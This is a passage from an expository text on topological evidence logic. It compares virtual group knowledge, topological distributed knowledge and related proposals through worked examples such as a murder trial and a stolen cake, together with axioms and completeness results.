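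- Bob knows that he did not eat it, so his hard evidence is {a, c}. He has found the tin, which gives him the soft evidence {c}.
- Charles drank too much the day before and can't rule out any world for certain. Bob's mother says that Bob was with her, which gives Charles the soft evidence {a, c}.

The first group is Bob and Charles, whose cells have only the worlds a and c in common. Inside this pooled cell, the only non-empty open sets in their join topology are {c} and {a, c}. Since {c} overlaps both of these sets, the group believes that Charles ate the cake. Charles himself believes only that Bob did not eat it, but he would come to share Bob's suspicion if they pooled their evidence. The group belief is not knowledge, because {c} does not contain the actual world. The group has hard evidence that Bob is innocent, while Charles on his own has only soft evidence for this.

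If we add Alice to the group, the pooled cell shrinks to {a}. The three roommates now have hard evidence that Alice ate the cake. The tin no longer supports any belief about Charles, because {c} lies outside the pooled cell.

### When a group's attitude is distributed

In these examples, the group's evidence seems to be nothing more than its members' evidence put together. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes make this idea precise for any group operator Γ, where Γ_I P might mean that group I has evidence for P, believes P or knows P. They call the operator distributed if it always meets the following condition:

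Γ_I P is true at x if and only if there is a proposition P_i for each member i such that every Γ_i P_i is true at x and the P_i together imply P.

If an operator is distributed, we can work out the group's attitudes from each member's attitudes. The standard example is distributed knowledge in possible-worlds models. The propositions P_i can be any sets of worlds, even ones the members have no sentences to express, as in the two-coin example.

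By contrast, "someone in the group knows P" is not distributed. For example, what Anne and Bill know together implies q, but neither knows q. This operator still grows with the group, because adding a member never removes a person who knows P. So growing with the group is not enough to make an operator distributed.

Hard group evidence is distributed. The proof has two directions:

1. Suppose that the group has hard evidence for P at x, so that Π_I(x) ⊆ P. Let each P_i be the member's own cell, Π_i(x). Each member has hard evidence for her cell, and the cells together imply P because their intersection is Π_I(x).
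2. Suppose that each member has hard evidence for some P_i, and that these propositions together imply P. Each cell Π_i(x) lies inside P_i, so the intersection of the cells lies inside the intersection of the P_i, and therefore inside P. The group has hard evidence for P.

The proof for true soft evidence is similar but uses the construction of the join topology:

1. Suppose that the group has true soft evidence for P at x. Then some U in τ_I contains x and lies inside P. Since U is a union of intersections with one open set U_i from each member, at least one of these intersections contains x. Let each P_i be the set U_i from that intersection. It contains x and is open for member i, so she has true soft evidence for it. The sets U_i together imply P because their intersection lies inside U.
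2. Suppose that each member has true soft evidence for some P_i, and that these propositions together imply P. Then each member has an open set V_i that contains x and lies inside P_i. The intersection of the V_i is open in the join topology, contains x and lies inside P. The group has true soft evidence for P.

It follows that both kinds of evidence grow with the group. Suppose a group has evidence for P because its members have evidence for propositions that together imply P. When new members join, we keep these propositions and assign X to each newcomer. Everyone has evidence for X, and adding it does not change what the propositions imply, so the larger group also has evidence for P. We can also see this from the larger group's cells, which are the same or smaller, and its topology, which contains every open set in the smaller group's topology.

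Group belief does not always grow in this way, since Bob and Charles's belief about who ate the cake disappears once Alice joins them. But that belief was false, so it was not knowledge. Suppose instead that one member knows P because she has a true justification U. After pooling, U is still open and contains the actual world, so the group has true evidence for P. But to know P, the group must also have a justification for P, and U may no longer be one. The other members' hard evidence can help U remain a justification by shrinking the cell, which leaves less evidence for U to overlap, but their soft evidence can make this harder by adding new open sets inside the cell that U must also overlap.

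## How shared evidence can destroy what members know

Baltag and colleagues give the example of a murder trial in which two people each know that the accused is guilty. If they shared all their evidence, neither would even believe that the accused is guilty.

### The trial of Charles

Charles, a lawyer, is on trial for murdering his wife, Daisy. Alice is the jury foreperson, and Bob is the lead detective. The evidence concerns whether Charles killed Daisy and whether he intended to. In the story, killing and intent to kill are each a crime, so Charles is innocent only if he neither killed Daisy nor intended to.

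| World | Charles killed Daisy | He intended to kill her | Guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | no | yes |
| w2 (actual) | yes | yes | yes |
| w3 | no | no | no |
| w4 | no | yes | yes |

Alice and Bob each have one true and one false piece of evidence. The court has excluded Bob's evidence, so Alice has not seen it, and Bob has not heard the testimony in court.

| Who has it | Evidence | Worlds that fit it | True? |
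|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | A colleague testifies that Charles asked about collecting life insurance after a sudden death, a week after insuring Daisy and days before she died. | {w2, w4}: he intended to kill her | yes |
| Alice | His friend Ed testifies that the two of them were watching television at home. | {w3, w4}: he did not kill her | no, Ed is lying |
| Bob | A man who was drunk at the time told the police that he saw Charles kill Daisy. | {w1, w2}: he killed her | yes |
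| Bob | Charles gave the police love letters to Daisy going back more than ten years. | {w1, w3}: he did not intend to kill her | no, he forged them in the past week |

Neither Alice nor Bob has hard evidence about the case, so each has a single cell, the set X of all four worlds. Combining their own evidence gives Alice {w4} and Bob {w1}. Their topologies are:

- Alice: ∅, {w4}, {w2, w4}, {w3, w4}, {w2, w3, w4}, X
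- Bob: ∅, {w1}, {w1, w2}, {w1, w3}, {w1, w2, w3}, X

All of Alice's non-empty open sets contain w4, so any two of them overlap, which makes them all dense. One of them, {w2, w4}, contains the actual world and lies inside the set of worlds where Charles is guilty, so it is a true justification and Alice knows that he is guilty. Bob knows it too, because {w1, w2} is a true justification for him.

Alice and Bob disagree about almost everything else. Alice's strongest belief is {w4}, that Charles intended to kill Daisy but did not kill her. Bob's is {w1}, that Charles killed her without intending to. Both beliefs are false, but Alice and Bob each also have a true justification for the verdict.

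When they pool their evidence, the two true items combine to give {w2} and the two false items combine to give {w3}. They already had {w1} and {w4}, so every one-world set is now open, and therefore every set of worlds is open. A dense set must overlap all four one-world sets, so only X is dense, and the pair has only trivial beliefs about the case. In particular, they cannot believe that Charles is guilty, because {w3} is evidence that he is innocent and contradicts anything that could justify a belief in his guilt.

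As in the first attempt to model Loretta and her accountant, Alice and Bob each know what the other believes, which does not fit the story. Adding worlds where their evidence differs, and putting these in separate cells, would correct this. It would not change the result of pooling, because the pair's cell would contain only the worlds where both have their actual evidence.

### The objection from Group Monotonicity

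Group Monotonicity is the principle that a group knows whatever any of its subgroups or members knows:

K_J P → K_I P, whenever J is part of I.

A group can fail to know something that one of its members knows, or even something that all of them know. In the murder trial, every member knows that Charles is guilty, but the group doesn't even believe it. Virtual group knowledge therefore doesn't fit into Halpern and Moses's hierarchy, where anything that everyone knows is also distributed knowledge.

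Ramírez Abarca and Fernández González both saw this as a reason to look for another definition. Alice and Bob together have all of Alice's evidence and more, so if she can establish that Charles is guilty, it seems strange that the two of them can't. The wise man who has been told what each member knows would know it, since both of them would tell him so. Both critics proposed definitions that preserve the principle. Ramírez Abarca redefined individual knowledge, and Fernández González combined the members' justifications instead of their evidence.

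Baltag and colleagues reply that the failure is "a feature, not a bug". They want members to be able to turn group knowledge into individual knowledge by communicating. Van der Hoek and colleagues had made a similar demand when they questioned the use of group knowledge that members can never make explicit. To apply this test, we need to describe what happens when people share fallible evidence.

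### Evidence-sharing as a change of the model

The action share_I represents the members of group I sharing all their hard and soft evidence. It works like resolution, except that the members' topologies change as well as their partitions:

- Each member of I now has the group's partition Π_I and the group's topology τ_I.
- Everyone else keeps her old partition and topology.

Baltag and colleagues state that after this action, each member's attitudes are exactly what the group's were before it. For knowledge, this means that for every set of worlds P and every member i of I:

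K_i P after share_I = K_I P before share_I

The proof is to apply the definition of knowledge to the new model. Member i knows P at x after the sharing if and only if some set U in her new topology contains x, lies inside P and is locally dense at x. Her new topology is τ_I and her new cell at x is Π_I(x). Closure depends only on the topology, so her new closure operator is Cl_I. She therefore knows P at x if and only if some U in τ_I contains x, with U ⊆ P and Π_I(x) ⊆ Cl_I(U), which is the definition of K_I P in the old model. The same substitution works for belief and for both kinds of evidence.

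After sharing, all the members have the same topology and partition, so whatever one member knows, they all know. By positive introspection, they know that they all know it, and so on. Virtual group knowledge of a plain fact therefore becomes common knowledge among them, as distributed knowledge does after resolution.

The theorem is about sets of worlds. Sharing evidence can make sentences about knowledge false, as it does with Moore sentences, so these sentences need separate laws.

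The theorem cannot settle the dispute by itself, because its proof is only a substitution. It shows that virtual group knowledge is what members would know after one particular kind of sharing. The defence also requires a reason to think that this is the right kind, and that members could not share their evidence in a better way that keeps what they already know.

### Why members cannot share only what they know

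One obvious suggestion is for Alice and Bob to tell each other only what they know. They could in S5, because fully introspective agents can identify exactly what they do and don't know. Logics of resolution and of reading other agents' information rely on this ability.

If knowledge is fallible, members cannot limit what they share to what they know. Alice knows that Charles intended to kill Daisy, but she also falsely believes that he did not kill her. {w3, w4} is just as much a justification for her as {w2, w4} is, and whoever believes something also believes that she knows it. If somebody asked Alice to report only her knowledge, she would sincerely report both beliefs and would not leave out any of her evidence. The same is true of Bob.

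According to Baltag and colleagues, the best such agents can do is share either all their beliefs or all their evidence, and then form new beliefs from the result. They also argue that fallible knowledge has to be open to revision. If new evidence can defeat what a person knows, then evidence from another member of her group should be able to defeat it too.

Loretta's taxes are an example. She knew she owed $500 until somebody falsely told her that she did not. Suppose this person's only evidence is the misleading set {3}. The join topology for the two of them is the smallest topology that contains both Loretta's evidence and {3}, which is the topology she had after hearing the false report. Before they share their evidence, Loretta knows what she owes, but the two of them as a group do not.

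We can turn any case of defeated knowledge into a counterexample in this way, by giving the defeating evidence to a second agent who has no other evidence. So three claims cannot all be true:

- Group knowledge is what members would know after sharing all their evidence.
- New evidence can destroy knowledge.
- Group Monotonicity holds.

This is why dos Santos Gomes holds that a fallible notion of knowledge requires Group Monotonicity to fail. The philosopher J. Adam Carter takes a similar view of groups in general. He finds it compelling that if defeaters can destroy individual knowledge, they can destroy group knowledge too. A critic can still reject dos Santos Gomes's claim, and the definitions that preserve monotonicity conflict with it.

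### Which evidence does the damage

We can test the defence by comparing full sharing with more selective sharing. In the table below, Alice and Bob each keep all their own evidence and add whatever the other shares. An agent's strongest belief is the smallest dense open set in the resulting topology, and everything else the agent believes follows from it.

| What they share | Alice's strongest belief | Bob's strongest belief | Who knows that Charles is guilty |
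|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {w4} | {w1} | both |
| Only the verdict "guilty" | {w4} | {w1} | both |
| Only the true items | {w2, w4} | {w1, w2} | both |
| Only the false items | {w3, w4} | {w1, w3} | neither |
| Everything | X | X | neither |

If Alice and Bob share only the true items, {w2, w4} and {w1, w2}, Alice then has {w2, w4}, {w3, w4} and {w1, w2}. Combining these gives {w2} and {w4}, and every non-empty open set contains at least one of these two worlds. Any set that contains both is therefore dense. Since {w2, w4} does, she still has a true justification for Charles's guilt. She also loses her false belief that he did not kill Daisy, because {w3, w4} does not overlap {w2}. By the same reasoning, Bob still knows that Charles is guilty and loses his false belief that the killing was unintended. A judge who heard only the two true items would know more than either of them, namely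 that Charles both killed Daisy and intended to.

So the loss comes from sharing the false items. Neither undermines the verdict on its own, because a man with an alibi may still have intended to kill, and a man without that intention may still have killed. They support his innocence only when combined. Alice already has one of them, so learning the other is enough to destroy her knowledge.

The critics might take this as support. They could say that the pair has everything it needs to know that Charles is guilty, and that a better exchange would preserve it. But Alice and Bob would have the same evidence in w3, where Charles is innocent. There, the insurance enquiry and the eyewitness would be misleading, and the alibi and the letters would point to the truth. If Alice and Bob followed a rule of sharing only {w2, w4} and {w1, w2}, both would still believe that an innocent man was guilty.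 No rule they could base on their evidence would select the true items in both worlds.

Full sharing leaves them in doubt in both worlds. In w2 this costs them something they knew, and in w3 it frees them from a mistake. Even in w2 it removes an error, because both of them had believed that exactly one of the two accusations was true. (It follows from {w4} and also from {w1}.)

Sharing only truths can also destroy knowledge. Loretta lost her knowledge when she read the accountant's letter, although it is true that the letter reports errors. Suppose the accountant's secretary has seen the letter, knows that it reports errors, and tells Loretta only this. Loretta then no longer knows what she owes, because she combines this fact with her mistaken trust in the accountant. So even if people could share only what they know, Group Monotonicity could fail for what they know afterwards. To prevent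 this, the listeners would also have to discard their own misleading evidence.

### Reliability and trust

The argument that Alice and Bob cannot select the true items assumes that they have no other information about their sources. But in the story, they know that the witness was drunk, that nobody has confirmed what he said, and that the court excluded the letters because they looked fabricated. The model still gives all evidence the same weight.

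If Alice and Bob reject the letters and pool the other three items, they have the same evidence that Alice had in the third row of the table, and both know that Charles is guilty. They would also know it if they rejected only Ed's alibi. Their doubts therefore depend on taking both false items seriously, which a sensible detective might not do.

The court's rules of evidence help, but rather crudely, because they exclude everything Bob has, including both a forgery and a true statement. This leaves Alice with her original evidence. On that evidence, she knows that Charles is guilty but falsely believes that he did not kill Daisy.

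Carter distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. A rebutting defeater counts against the truth of a belief, as Ed's alibi counts against the belief that Charles killed Daisy. An undercutting defeater indicates that a person formed the belief in an unreliable way. The witness's drunkenness is undercutting, because it gives us a reason to put less weight on what the witness said, but no reason to think that Charles did not kill Daisy. The four worlds cannot represent this, since they differ only on what Charles did and intended. We could add worlds that differ on whether the witness was reliable, much as Loretta's worlds differ on whether the letter is accurate. But we still could not give the witness's statement less weight without treating the doubts about him as equal to the statement.

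Carter adds that one defeater can defeat another. In the murder trial, no amount of further soft evidence can do this, just as ten more accountants could not restore Loretta's belief. Hard evidence could, because it can rule out w3. Charles remembers what he did, so his own hard evidence is {w2}. If he shared it with Alice and Bob, all three would know that he was guilty. Alice alone knows that Charles is guilty, but she and Bob as a group do not, and adding Charles to the group restores the knowledge.

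The update also assumes complete trust. Each member treats everything the others contribute as her own evidence. But Alice might hear about the love letters and refuse to believe they are genuine, or Bob might not mention a weak witness. Some evidence is also hard to pass on. *Justified Group Belief Is Evidentially Responsible* (Silva 2017) describes detectives who tell one another only their conclusions, and suggests they might have to because they lack the expertise to understand one another's evidence or the time to go through it.

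Exchanging only conclusions is also risky, as the second row of the table shows. If Alice and Bob say only "guilty", they find that they agree, see no reason to change their minds, and don't discover that they disagree about both accusations. They keep their knowledge, but they would be just as confident if Charles were innocent.

### Lackey's full-disclosure condition

Philosophers who study groups such as juries and companies have reached a similar position without using topology. The best-known example is Jennifer Lackey's account of when a group's belief is justified, which Silva quotes from an article of 2016. It has two conditions for a group to justifiedly believe P:

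1. A significant percentage of the operative members justifiedly believe P, and their bases for doing so are coherent when added together. (Operative members are those with a role in determining what the group believes.)
2. If the members fully disclosed their evidence about P and deliberated rationally about it, in accordance with the epistemic requirements on them as individuals and as a group, no further evidence would emerge that, added to these bases, makes P insufficiently probable.

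Suppose we ask whether Alice and Bob, as a group, justifiedly believe that Charles is guilty. They meet the first condition, because both have good reasons for the belief and their bases for it, that he intended to kill and that he did kill, are compatible. They fail the second, because full disclosure would reveal the alibi and the letters. If the four items then cancelled out and left the four worlds equally likely, the probability of guilt would be three quarters, which is too low to convict anyone of murder. Lackey's condition therefore gives the same verdict as virtual group belief.

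For Lackey, disclosure can only take justification away, because enough members must already have the belief. Virtual group belief, by contrast, can also include conclusions that no member has reached, such as Bob and Charles's suspicion about the cake. Lackey's standard is probability, so a forged letter could count for less than an honest witness. She also allows for special requirements on a group, so a jury required to disregard Bob's evidence could still justifiedly believe that Charles was guilty.

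In *When Do Groups Know*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Lackey argues that "groups cannot pick and choose what evidence is available to them". In Lackey's example, everyone at a tobacco company knows of the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but for legal and financial reasons they refuse to accept it as the company's evidence. If the members could decide what counted, the company might justifiedly believe, on the basis of a few small studies, that smoking was harmless, which Lackey considers absurd. The same reasoning supports pooling all of Alice's and Bob's evidence rather than a selection, even if some of it is inconvenient for the verdict.

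Unlike the topological account, Lackey's theory also takes into account evidence that members should have had. In an example that Silva adapts from her work, three detectives spend ten minutes looking into a missing painting and find strong evidence of theft. Five more minutes would have shown them that the curator had moved it for an exhibition. Their belief that somebody stole the painting is unjustified, even though all their evidence supports it. Sharing evidence cannot reveal this kind of failure, because it only combines what the members already have.

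In one version of Lackey's best-known kind of case, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, 99 prison guards each justifiedly believe that an inmate is planning an escape, but they disagree about who it is. Only Alan, Bart and Chris could be planning one. A third of the guards have evidence that it is Alan alone, a third that it is Bart alone, and a third that it is Chris alone. Lackey denies that the group justifiedly believes that anyone is planning an escape, because the guards' bases for believing it contradict one another. She also points out that 66 of the 99 justifiedly believe that Alan is not planning one, and that the same is true of Bart and of Chris. If the group believed whatever most of its members believe, it would believe both that somebody was planning an escape and that nobody was.

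On the topological definition, the guards as a group do believe that somebody is planning an escape. There are four possible worlds, one for each suspect and one where nobody is planning an escape. The guards' evidence consists of {Alan}, {Bart} and {Chris}. The union of these three sets overlaps every non-empty open set in the join topology, so it is a justification. If Alan is the culprit, the justification is also true. The 66 guards who suspect Bart or Chris then have a true belief based on false evidence, like Smith in the Gettier case. After sharing all their evidence, all 99 guards would know that somebody was planning an escape, but not who.

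Silva sides with Lackey on a similar case, in which three detectives suspect different thieves. He argues that because their total evidence does not support any of the three accusations, it does not support the claim that there was a theft. This step seems doubtful, because evidence can support the claim that one of several people did something without singling any of them out. In the topological model, the result depends on whether members have evidence that could combine to support the opposite conclusion. The guards who suspect Bart reject the accusation against Alan only because they think Bart is guilty. If three guards instead had independent evidence clearing Alan, Bart and Chris respectively, pooling it would produce evidence that nobody was planning an escape, and the group would no longer believe that anyone was.

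## Combining members' justifications instead of their evidence

Virtual group knowledge is vulnerable to every false item that any member holds. Fernández González proposed a definition that leaves such items out, and Baltag and colleagues developed it in *Topological Evidence Logics*. Each member supplies one true justification, and the group knows whatever these justifications together imply. For a group I:

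D_I P is true at x if and only if we can choose, for each member i, a locally dense open set U_i containing x so that the intersection of these sets lies inside P.

Each U_i has to be consistent with that member's own evidence, but not with anybody else's. To compare this topological distributed knowledge with virtual group knowledge, recall that an agent's locally dense open sets, together with ∅, form a topology, and that her knowledge is the interior in it. We can call this her dense-open topology. The two group notions then differ only in the order of two steps:

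- Virtual group knowledge is interior in the dense-open topology of the join.
- Topological distributed knowledge is interior in the join of the members' dense-open topologies.

In the murder trial, the order makes the greatest possible difference. All of Alice's and Bob's non-empty open sets are dense, so all of them can be combined. Their true justifications, {w2, w4} and {w1, w2}, share only w2, the actual world. The pair therefore has distributed knowledge of everything true in that world, including that Charles both killed Daisy and intended to. But their virtual group knowledge contains only what holds in all four worlds.

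Distributed knowledge would be just as complete if any of the other worlds were actual. In w3, for example, the true justifications would be the alibi and the love letters, and only w3 is consistent with both.

Group Monotonicity holds because a new member can always supply X, which is dense and true, and rules nothing out. The operator is also distributed in the earlier sense, since a group knows P exactly when its members know propositions that together imply P. In S5 models, where an agent's only evidence is her cells and their unions, all evidence is locally dense and the order of the steps does not matter. On both notions, a group then knows P exactly when P is true in every world that no member can rule out.

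A group can have virtual group knowledge of something without having topological distributed knowledge of it. Suppose the cook stole some silver, and the only suspects are the cook, the gardener and the butler. Agent a has one witness who accuses the cook and another who says it was the gardener or the butler. These contradict each other, so a has no beliefs about the thief. Agent b's only witness accuses the butler, so b's only informative justification is false. Neither agent has a true justification to contribute except the trivial one. But if they pool their evidence, every non-empty open set contains the cook or the butler, so "it was the cook or the butler" is dense as well as true. They therefore have virtual group knowledge, but not distributed knowledge, that the gardener is innocent.

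### Who could have this knowledge

Fernández González argues that pooling all the members' evidence describes a group's implicit evidence, whereas distributed knowledge should describe its implicit knowledge. The traditional wise man has learned what each member knows, but he need not take on their mistakes as well.

In an example from the thesis, Hana and Jonathan have each told Morwenna that they would be at a party. Hana is there, but Jonathan is not. Dean has evidence that the two of them are caring for an injured rabbit, so at most one of them is at the party. The model has three worlds, in which only Hana, only Jonathan or both of them are at the party. Morwenna knows that Hana is there, and Dean knows that only one of them is. A wise man who learns both facts can infer that Hana is there without Jonathan. But if Morwenna and Dean pool their evidence, they have evidence for each of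 the three worlds separately, and they no longer know that Hana is there.

This example seems to favor Fernández González more than the trial does, because Dean contributes only true evidence. The only false item is Morwenna's evidence about Jonathan, which did not undermine her knowledge about Hana until Dean's evidence contradicted it.

But the wise man would need a way to separate what Morwenna knows from her false belief that Jonathan is there too, and she could not do this for him.

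Baltag has since defended virtual group knowledge instead. He and his colleagues object that members cannot turn topological distributed knowledge into individual knowledge by communicating. In the trial, any rule for sharing evidence would leave Alice and Bob with the same beliefs in all four worlds, whereas their distributed knowledge picks out a different world each time.

Full sharing would even destroy their distributed knowledge, because it would leave them with no informative justifications to combine.

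Virtual group knowledge is what the members would know if they shared all their evidence, which is what matters to a jury deciding what to do next. Topological distributed knowledge is what follows from the things that members know already. A historian who had since discovered that Ed lied and that Charles forged the letters could use it to say how much of the truth Alice and Bob had between them. But the historian would be relying partly on that discovery, which neither Alice nor Bob had made, so it is misleading to describe topological distributed knowledge as "what the group could work out", even if "what the members' knowledge implies" is accurate.

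### The logic of topological distributed knowledge

Fernández González gives a short list of axioms for two agents, writing D for the distributed knowledge of the pair:

- the S4.2 principles for each K_i
- the S4 principles for D
- K_i φ → D φ: what a member knows, the group knows.

D obeys S4 because it is the interior operator of a topology. The third axiom holds because the other member can supply the whole space X as a justification. The same axioms work for any finite number of agents, as long as D refers to the whole group.

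The third axiom was part of this approach's appeal. Fernández González had earlier written an essay with Ethan Lewis that kept the pooled-evidence definition and denied that the failure of Monotonicity was a problem. That essay's logic seemed to have no axiom connecting what members know with what the group knows, which Fernández González found "rather strange".

The group's knowledge, unlike its members', does not satisfy the .2 axiom, ¬D¬Dφ → D¬D¬φ. We can see why in a model with five worlds. For each agent, the table lists the worlds that belong to all her true justifications. She knows a proposition only if it is true in all these worlds.

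| Actual world | a leaves open | b leaves open | Both leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 2, 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3, 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Agent a's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}, and agent b's are {1, 2, 3, 5} and {4}. In worlds 1, 2 and 3, all of a's evidence fits world 4 and all of b's fits world 5. All of this evidence is therefore locally dense, and each agent has a false belief about which world is actual.

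Let p be true only in world 2. The pair has distributed knowledge of p in world 2, and distributed knowledge that p is false in world 3. In world 1, ¬D¬Dp is true because the pair can't rule out world 2, and D¬D¬p is false because the pair can't rule out world 3.

The axiom holds for each agent alone because her links from worlds 2 and 3 lead to a common world, which is world 4 for a and world 5 for b. After we intersect the two agents' links, neither world 4 nor world 5 can be reached from both 2 and 3.

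For one agent, believing φ is equivalent to not knowing that she doesn't know φ. If we defined the group's belief from D in the same way, the pair in world 1 would believe both p and its negation. Virtual group knowledge avoids this because it treats the group as a single agent. In world 1, the pair's pooled cell is {1, 2, 3} and its strongest justification is {2, 3}. The pair therefore has the false but consistent belief that it is in world 2 or world 3, without believing either in particular.

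### How the completeness proof works

Fernández González shows that the axioms are complete by constructing a counterexample to every sentence they do not prove. The proof starts from maximal consistent sets, which are sets of sentences that describe a situation as fully as possible without contradicting the axioms. For agent i, a set T links to a set S if S contains every φ for which T contains K_i φ. Links for D are defined the same way, with D in place of K_i. Because of the axiom K_i φ → D φ, every link for D is also a link for both agents.

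Two sets may have links for both agents but none for D, in which case the model would leave open worlds that the sentences with D exclude. Using paths as worlds instead of sets avoids this problem. Each path starts from a set that contains the negation of the unprovable sentence, and each further step follows a link and is labelled a, b or D. From a given path, agent a leaves open the extensions whose new steps are all labelled a or D, and agent b those whose new steps are all labelled b or D. Since a path has only one immediate predecessor, both agents leave open the same extension only if every new step is labelled D, so the intersection of what they leave open is exactly what D requires.

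However, branches of this tree never rejoin, so the extensions of a path do not form a locally dense set. For each agent, the proof therefore builds a larger justification, made up roughly of the paths whose final set is linked, for that agent, to the final set of the current path. These paths can lie on other branches of the same cell. By the .2 axiom, the final sets of any two paths in a cell link to some common set. So every path in the cell has an extension inside the justification, which makes the justification locally dense.

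A stricter condition applies to paths that the agent can reach from the start of the cell by D-steps alone. This ensures that two agents' justifications overlap only in paths with final sets that D leaves open. A sentence is then true at a path exactly when the path's final set contains it, so the unprovable sentence is false at the starting path.

### Evidence that agents could still learn

Ramírez Abarca's 2015 thesis preserved Group Monotonicity in a different way. It starts from a counterexample with two worlds, w and v, where p is true only in w, the actual world. Agent 1's only informative evidence is {w} and agent 2's is {v}, so agent 1 knows p but the pair does not.

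The models in the thesis have two agents, each with a partition and a topology, plus a third topology that represents learnable evidence. Learnable evidence includes everything either agent already has and may include more. To know P, an agent must already have true evidence for P that is consistent with all the learnable evidence inside her cell. The pair has distributed knowledge of P if one piece of evidence from each agent can be combined into true evidence for P that is consistent with all the learnable evidence inside the pooled cell.

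The group now knows whatever a member knows, because the test for individual knowledge already covers the other agent's evidence. In the two-world example, agent 1 doesn't know p, since {v} is learnable. In the murder trial, the learnable evidence includes evidence for each of the four worlds, so neither Alice nor Bob knows that Charles is guilty.

Ramírez Abarca proved the completeness of a logic for these models. Here D does obey S4.2, and a further axiom connects it with individual knowledge:

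¬K_i¬K_i φ → K_i¬D¬φ

If, for all an agent knows, she knows φ, then she knows that the group does not have distributed knowledge of ¬φ. This axiom implies the .2 axiom for individuals, because the group has distributed knowledge of anything a member knows.

Ramírez Abarca calls this knowledge irrevocable and concedes that it may be too strong for some tastes. It also breaks the principle of full belief, that an agent who believes something also believes that she knows it, because belief depends only on the evidence she has now, while knowledge depends on what she could learn. A weaker version, which requires consistency only with true evidence she could learn, did not fit well with the traditional properties of distributed knowledge.

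Fernández González raises two further problems. First, it is unclear how the definition generalises the single-agent theory. Second, what one agent knows depends on evidence that only the other has, so we cannot study each agent's private knowledge without including distributed knowledge in the model. The second problem seems more serious. Whether Alice knows something should not depend on a letter in a police file that she has never seen, at least if knowledge is something she could later lose because of such a letter.

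Each of the three proposals gives up a different claim from the inconsistent set in the last section. Ramírez Abarca gives up the claim that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Fernández González gives up the claim that group knowledge is what members would know after sharing all their evidence. The defenders of virtual group knowledge give up Group Monotonicity.

In *Evidence in Epistemic Logic*, Özgün (2017) models several agents by evaluating sentences at a world together with a neighbourhood, an open set that contains that world, rather than at a world alone as in the models discussed so far. The neighbourhood represents the information gathered so far, and learning more means moving to a smaller one while the world stays the same. Baltag and colleagues accept that this generalises the single-agent case without the conceptual problems of Ramírez Abarca's models, but they prefer to evaluate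 sentences at worlds. Özgün's logic concerns absolutely certain knowledge and what agents could come to know, so it does not settle what a group knows when its members' knowledge is fallible.

### Common knowledge as a shared true justification

Common knowledge raises a similar question about the order of steps. Ramírez Abarca found that the obvious definition, which takes the open sets that both agents have and keeps those that are dense among them, can give a pair common knowledge of something one of them does not know. Suppose that agent 1 has only {w}, while agent 2 has both {w} and {v}. The only informative evidence they share is {w}, and no other shared evidence contradicts it. The pair would then have common knowledge of p in world w, although agent 2, whose own evidence conflicts, does not know p.

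Fernández González again selects the justifications first. Two agents have common knowledge of P at x if they share a true justification for P, meaning a set that contains x, lies inside P, and is open and locally dense for both of them. In the murder trial, Alice and Bob both know that Charles is guilty, but for different reasons. The only justification they share is X, so his guilt is not common knowledge.

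This definition departs from the usual one, which builds common knowledge up level by level. In 1988 the logician Jon Barwise distinguished this iterated reading from a fixed-point reading, on which P is common knowledge when everyone knows both P and that P is common knowledge. Barwise thought the fixed-point reading was the right analysis of the ordinary notion. The two readings are equivalent in possible-worlds models, but van Benthem and Sarenac showed in 2004 that they can differ in topological ones. A shared true justification corresponds to the fixed-point reading. If both agents have the justification U for P, then both know P throughout U, so both know throughout U that they both know P, and so on.

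The converse can fail because an infinite intersection of open sets need not be open, so there may be evidence for each level of the iteration but no single piece of evidence for all of them. Suppose that in world n, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, exactly n messages have got through between agents a and b, and that in world ∞ infinitely many have. Let p be the statement that at least one message has got through, which is false only in world 0. None of a's evidence separates 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on, and none of b's separates 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. In world ∞, both agents have evidence, for every n, that at least n messages have got through, but neither has a single piece of evidence that rules out all finite numbers. To make all their evidence dense, we add one more world that is consistent with every piece of it and in which p is true.

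Agent a does not know p in world 1, so "everyone knows p" fails in worlds 0 and 1. "Everyone knows that everyone knows p" fails in world 2 as well, and each further level fails in one more world. In world ∞, both agents have evidence that rules out any finite number of these worlds, so every level holds there.

But they have no shared justification for p in world ∞. Such a justification would have to contain ∞, and therefore some finite number m. One of the agents cannot separate m from m − 1, so the justification would contain m − 1 too. By the same reasoning it would contain m − 2, and eventually 0, where p is false.

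Fernández González lists laws for this notion of common knowledge, writing E for "everyone knows":

- the S4 principles for C
- Cφ → E(Cφ ∧ φ): if φ is common knowledge, everyone knows this and knows φ.
- C(φ → Eφ) → (Eφ → Cφ): if it is common knowledge that φ is true only if everyone knows it, then φ is common knowledge as soon as everyone knows it.

All of them hold in these models, together with S4.2 for each agent. Both the thesis and the later paper leave open whether they are complete.

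## The laws of group knowledge and group belief

In the murder trial, both members know that Charles is guilty, but the group does not even believe it, so a group can fail to know what all its members know. Virtual group knowledge still obeys some laws that connect a group to its members. Baltag and colleagues found a complete list of these laws for a language that mentions only individuals and the full group. Their proof relies on a simpler logic of group evidence.

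### The logic of group evidence

The language of this logic has atomic facts, "not", "and" and two operators for each group I: [∀]_I for hard evidence and □_I for true soft evidence. Its axioms are:

- the S5 principles for each [∀]_I
- the S4 principles for each □_I
- Monotonicity: [∀]_J φ → [∀]_I φ and □_J φ → □_I φ, if J is part of I.
- Inclusion: [∀]_I φ → □_I φ. Hard evidence is also soft evidence.

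S5 holds because a group's cells form a partition, and S4 holds because □_I is the interior in the join topology. Monotonicity holds because both kinds of evidence are distributed, and inclusion holds because every cell is open. The axioms are complete. The logic is also decidable, meaning a computer can work out whether any given sentence is true in all models.

The same language can express group belief and virtual group knowledge:

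- B_I φ ↔ [∀]_I ◇_I □_I φ
- K_I φ ↔ □_I φ ∧ B_I φ

Here ◇_I φ is short for ¬□_I ¬φ and means that the group has no true evidence against φ. The first formula shows that group belief need not grow with the group, because when new members join, [∀]_I and □_I grow but ◇_I shrinks.

### Three laws in place of Group Monotonicity

To reason about knowledge and belief without mentioning evidence, we can use a language that has only K and B, for each individual i and for the full group A. Stalnaker's principles hold for the group as well as for each individual. Three more axioms connect the group with its members:

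- Super-introspection: B_i φ → K_A B_i φ
- Weak monotonicity: (K_i φ ∧ B_A φ) → K_A φ
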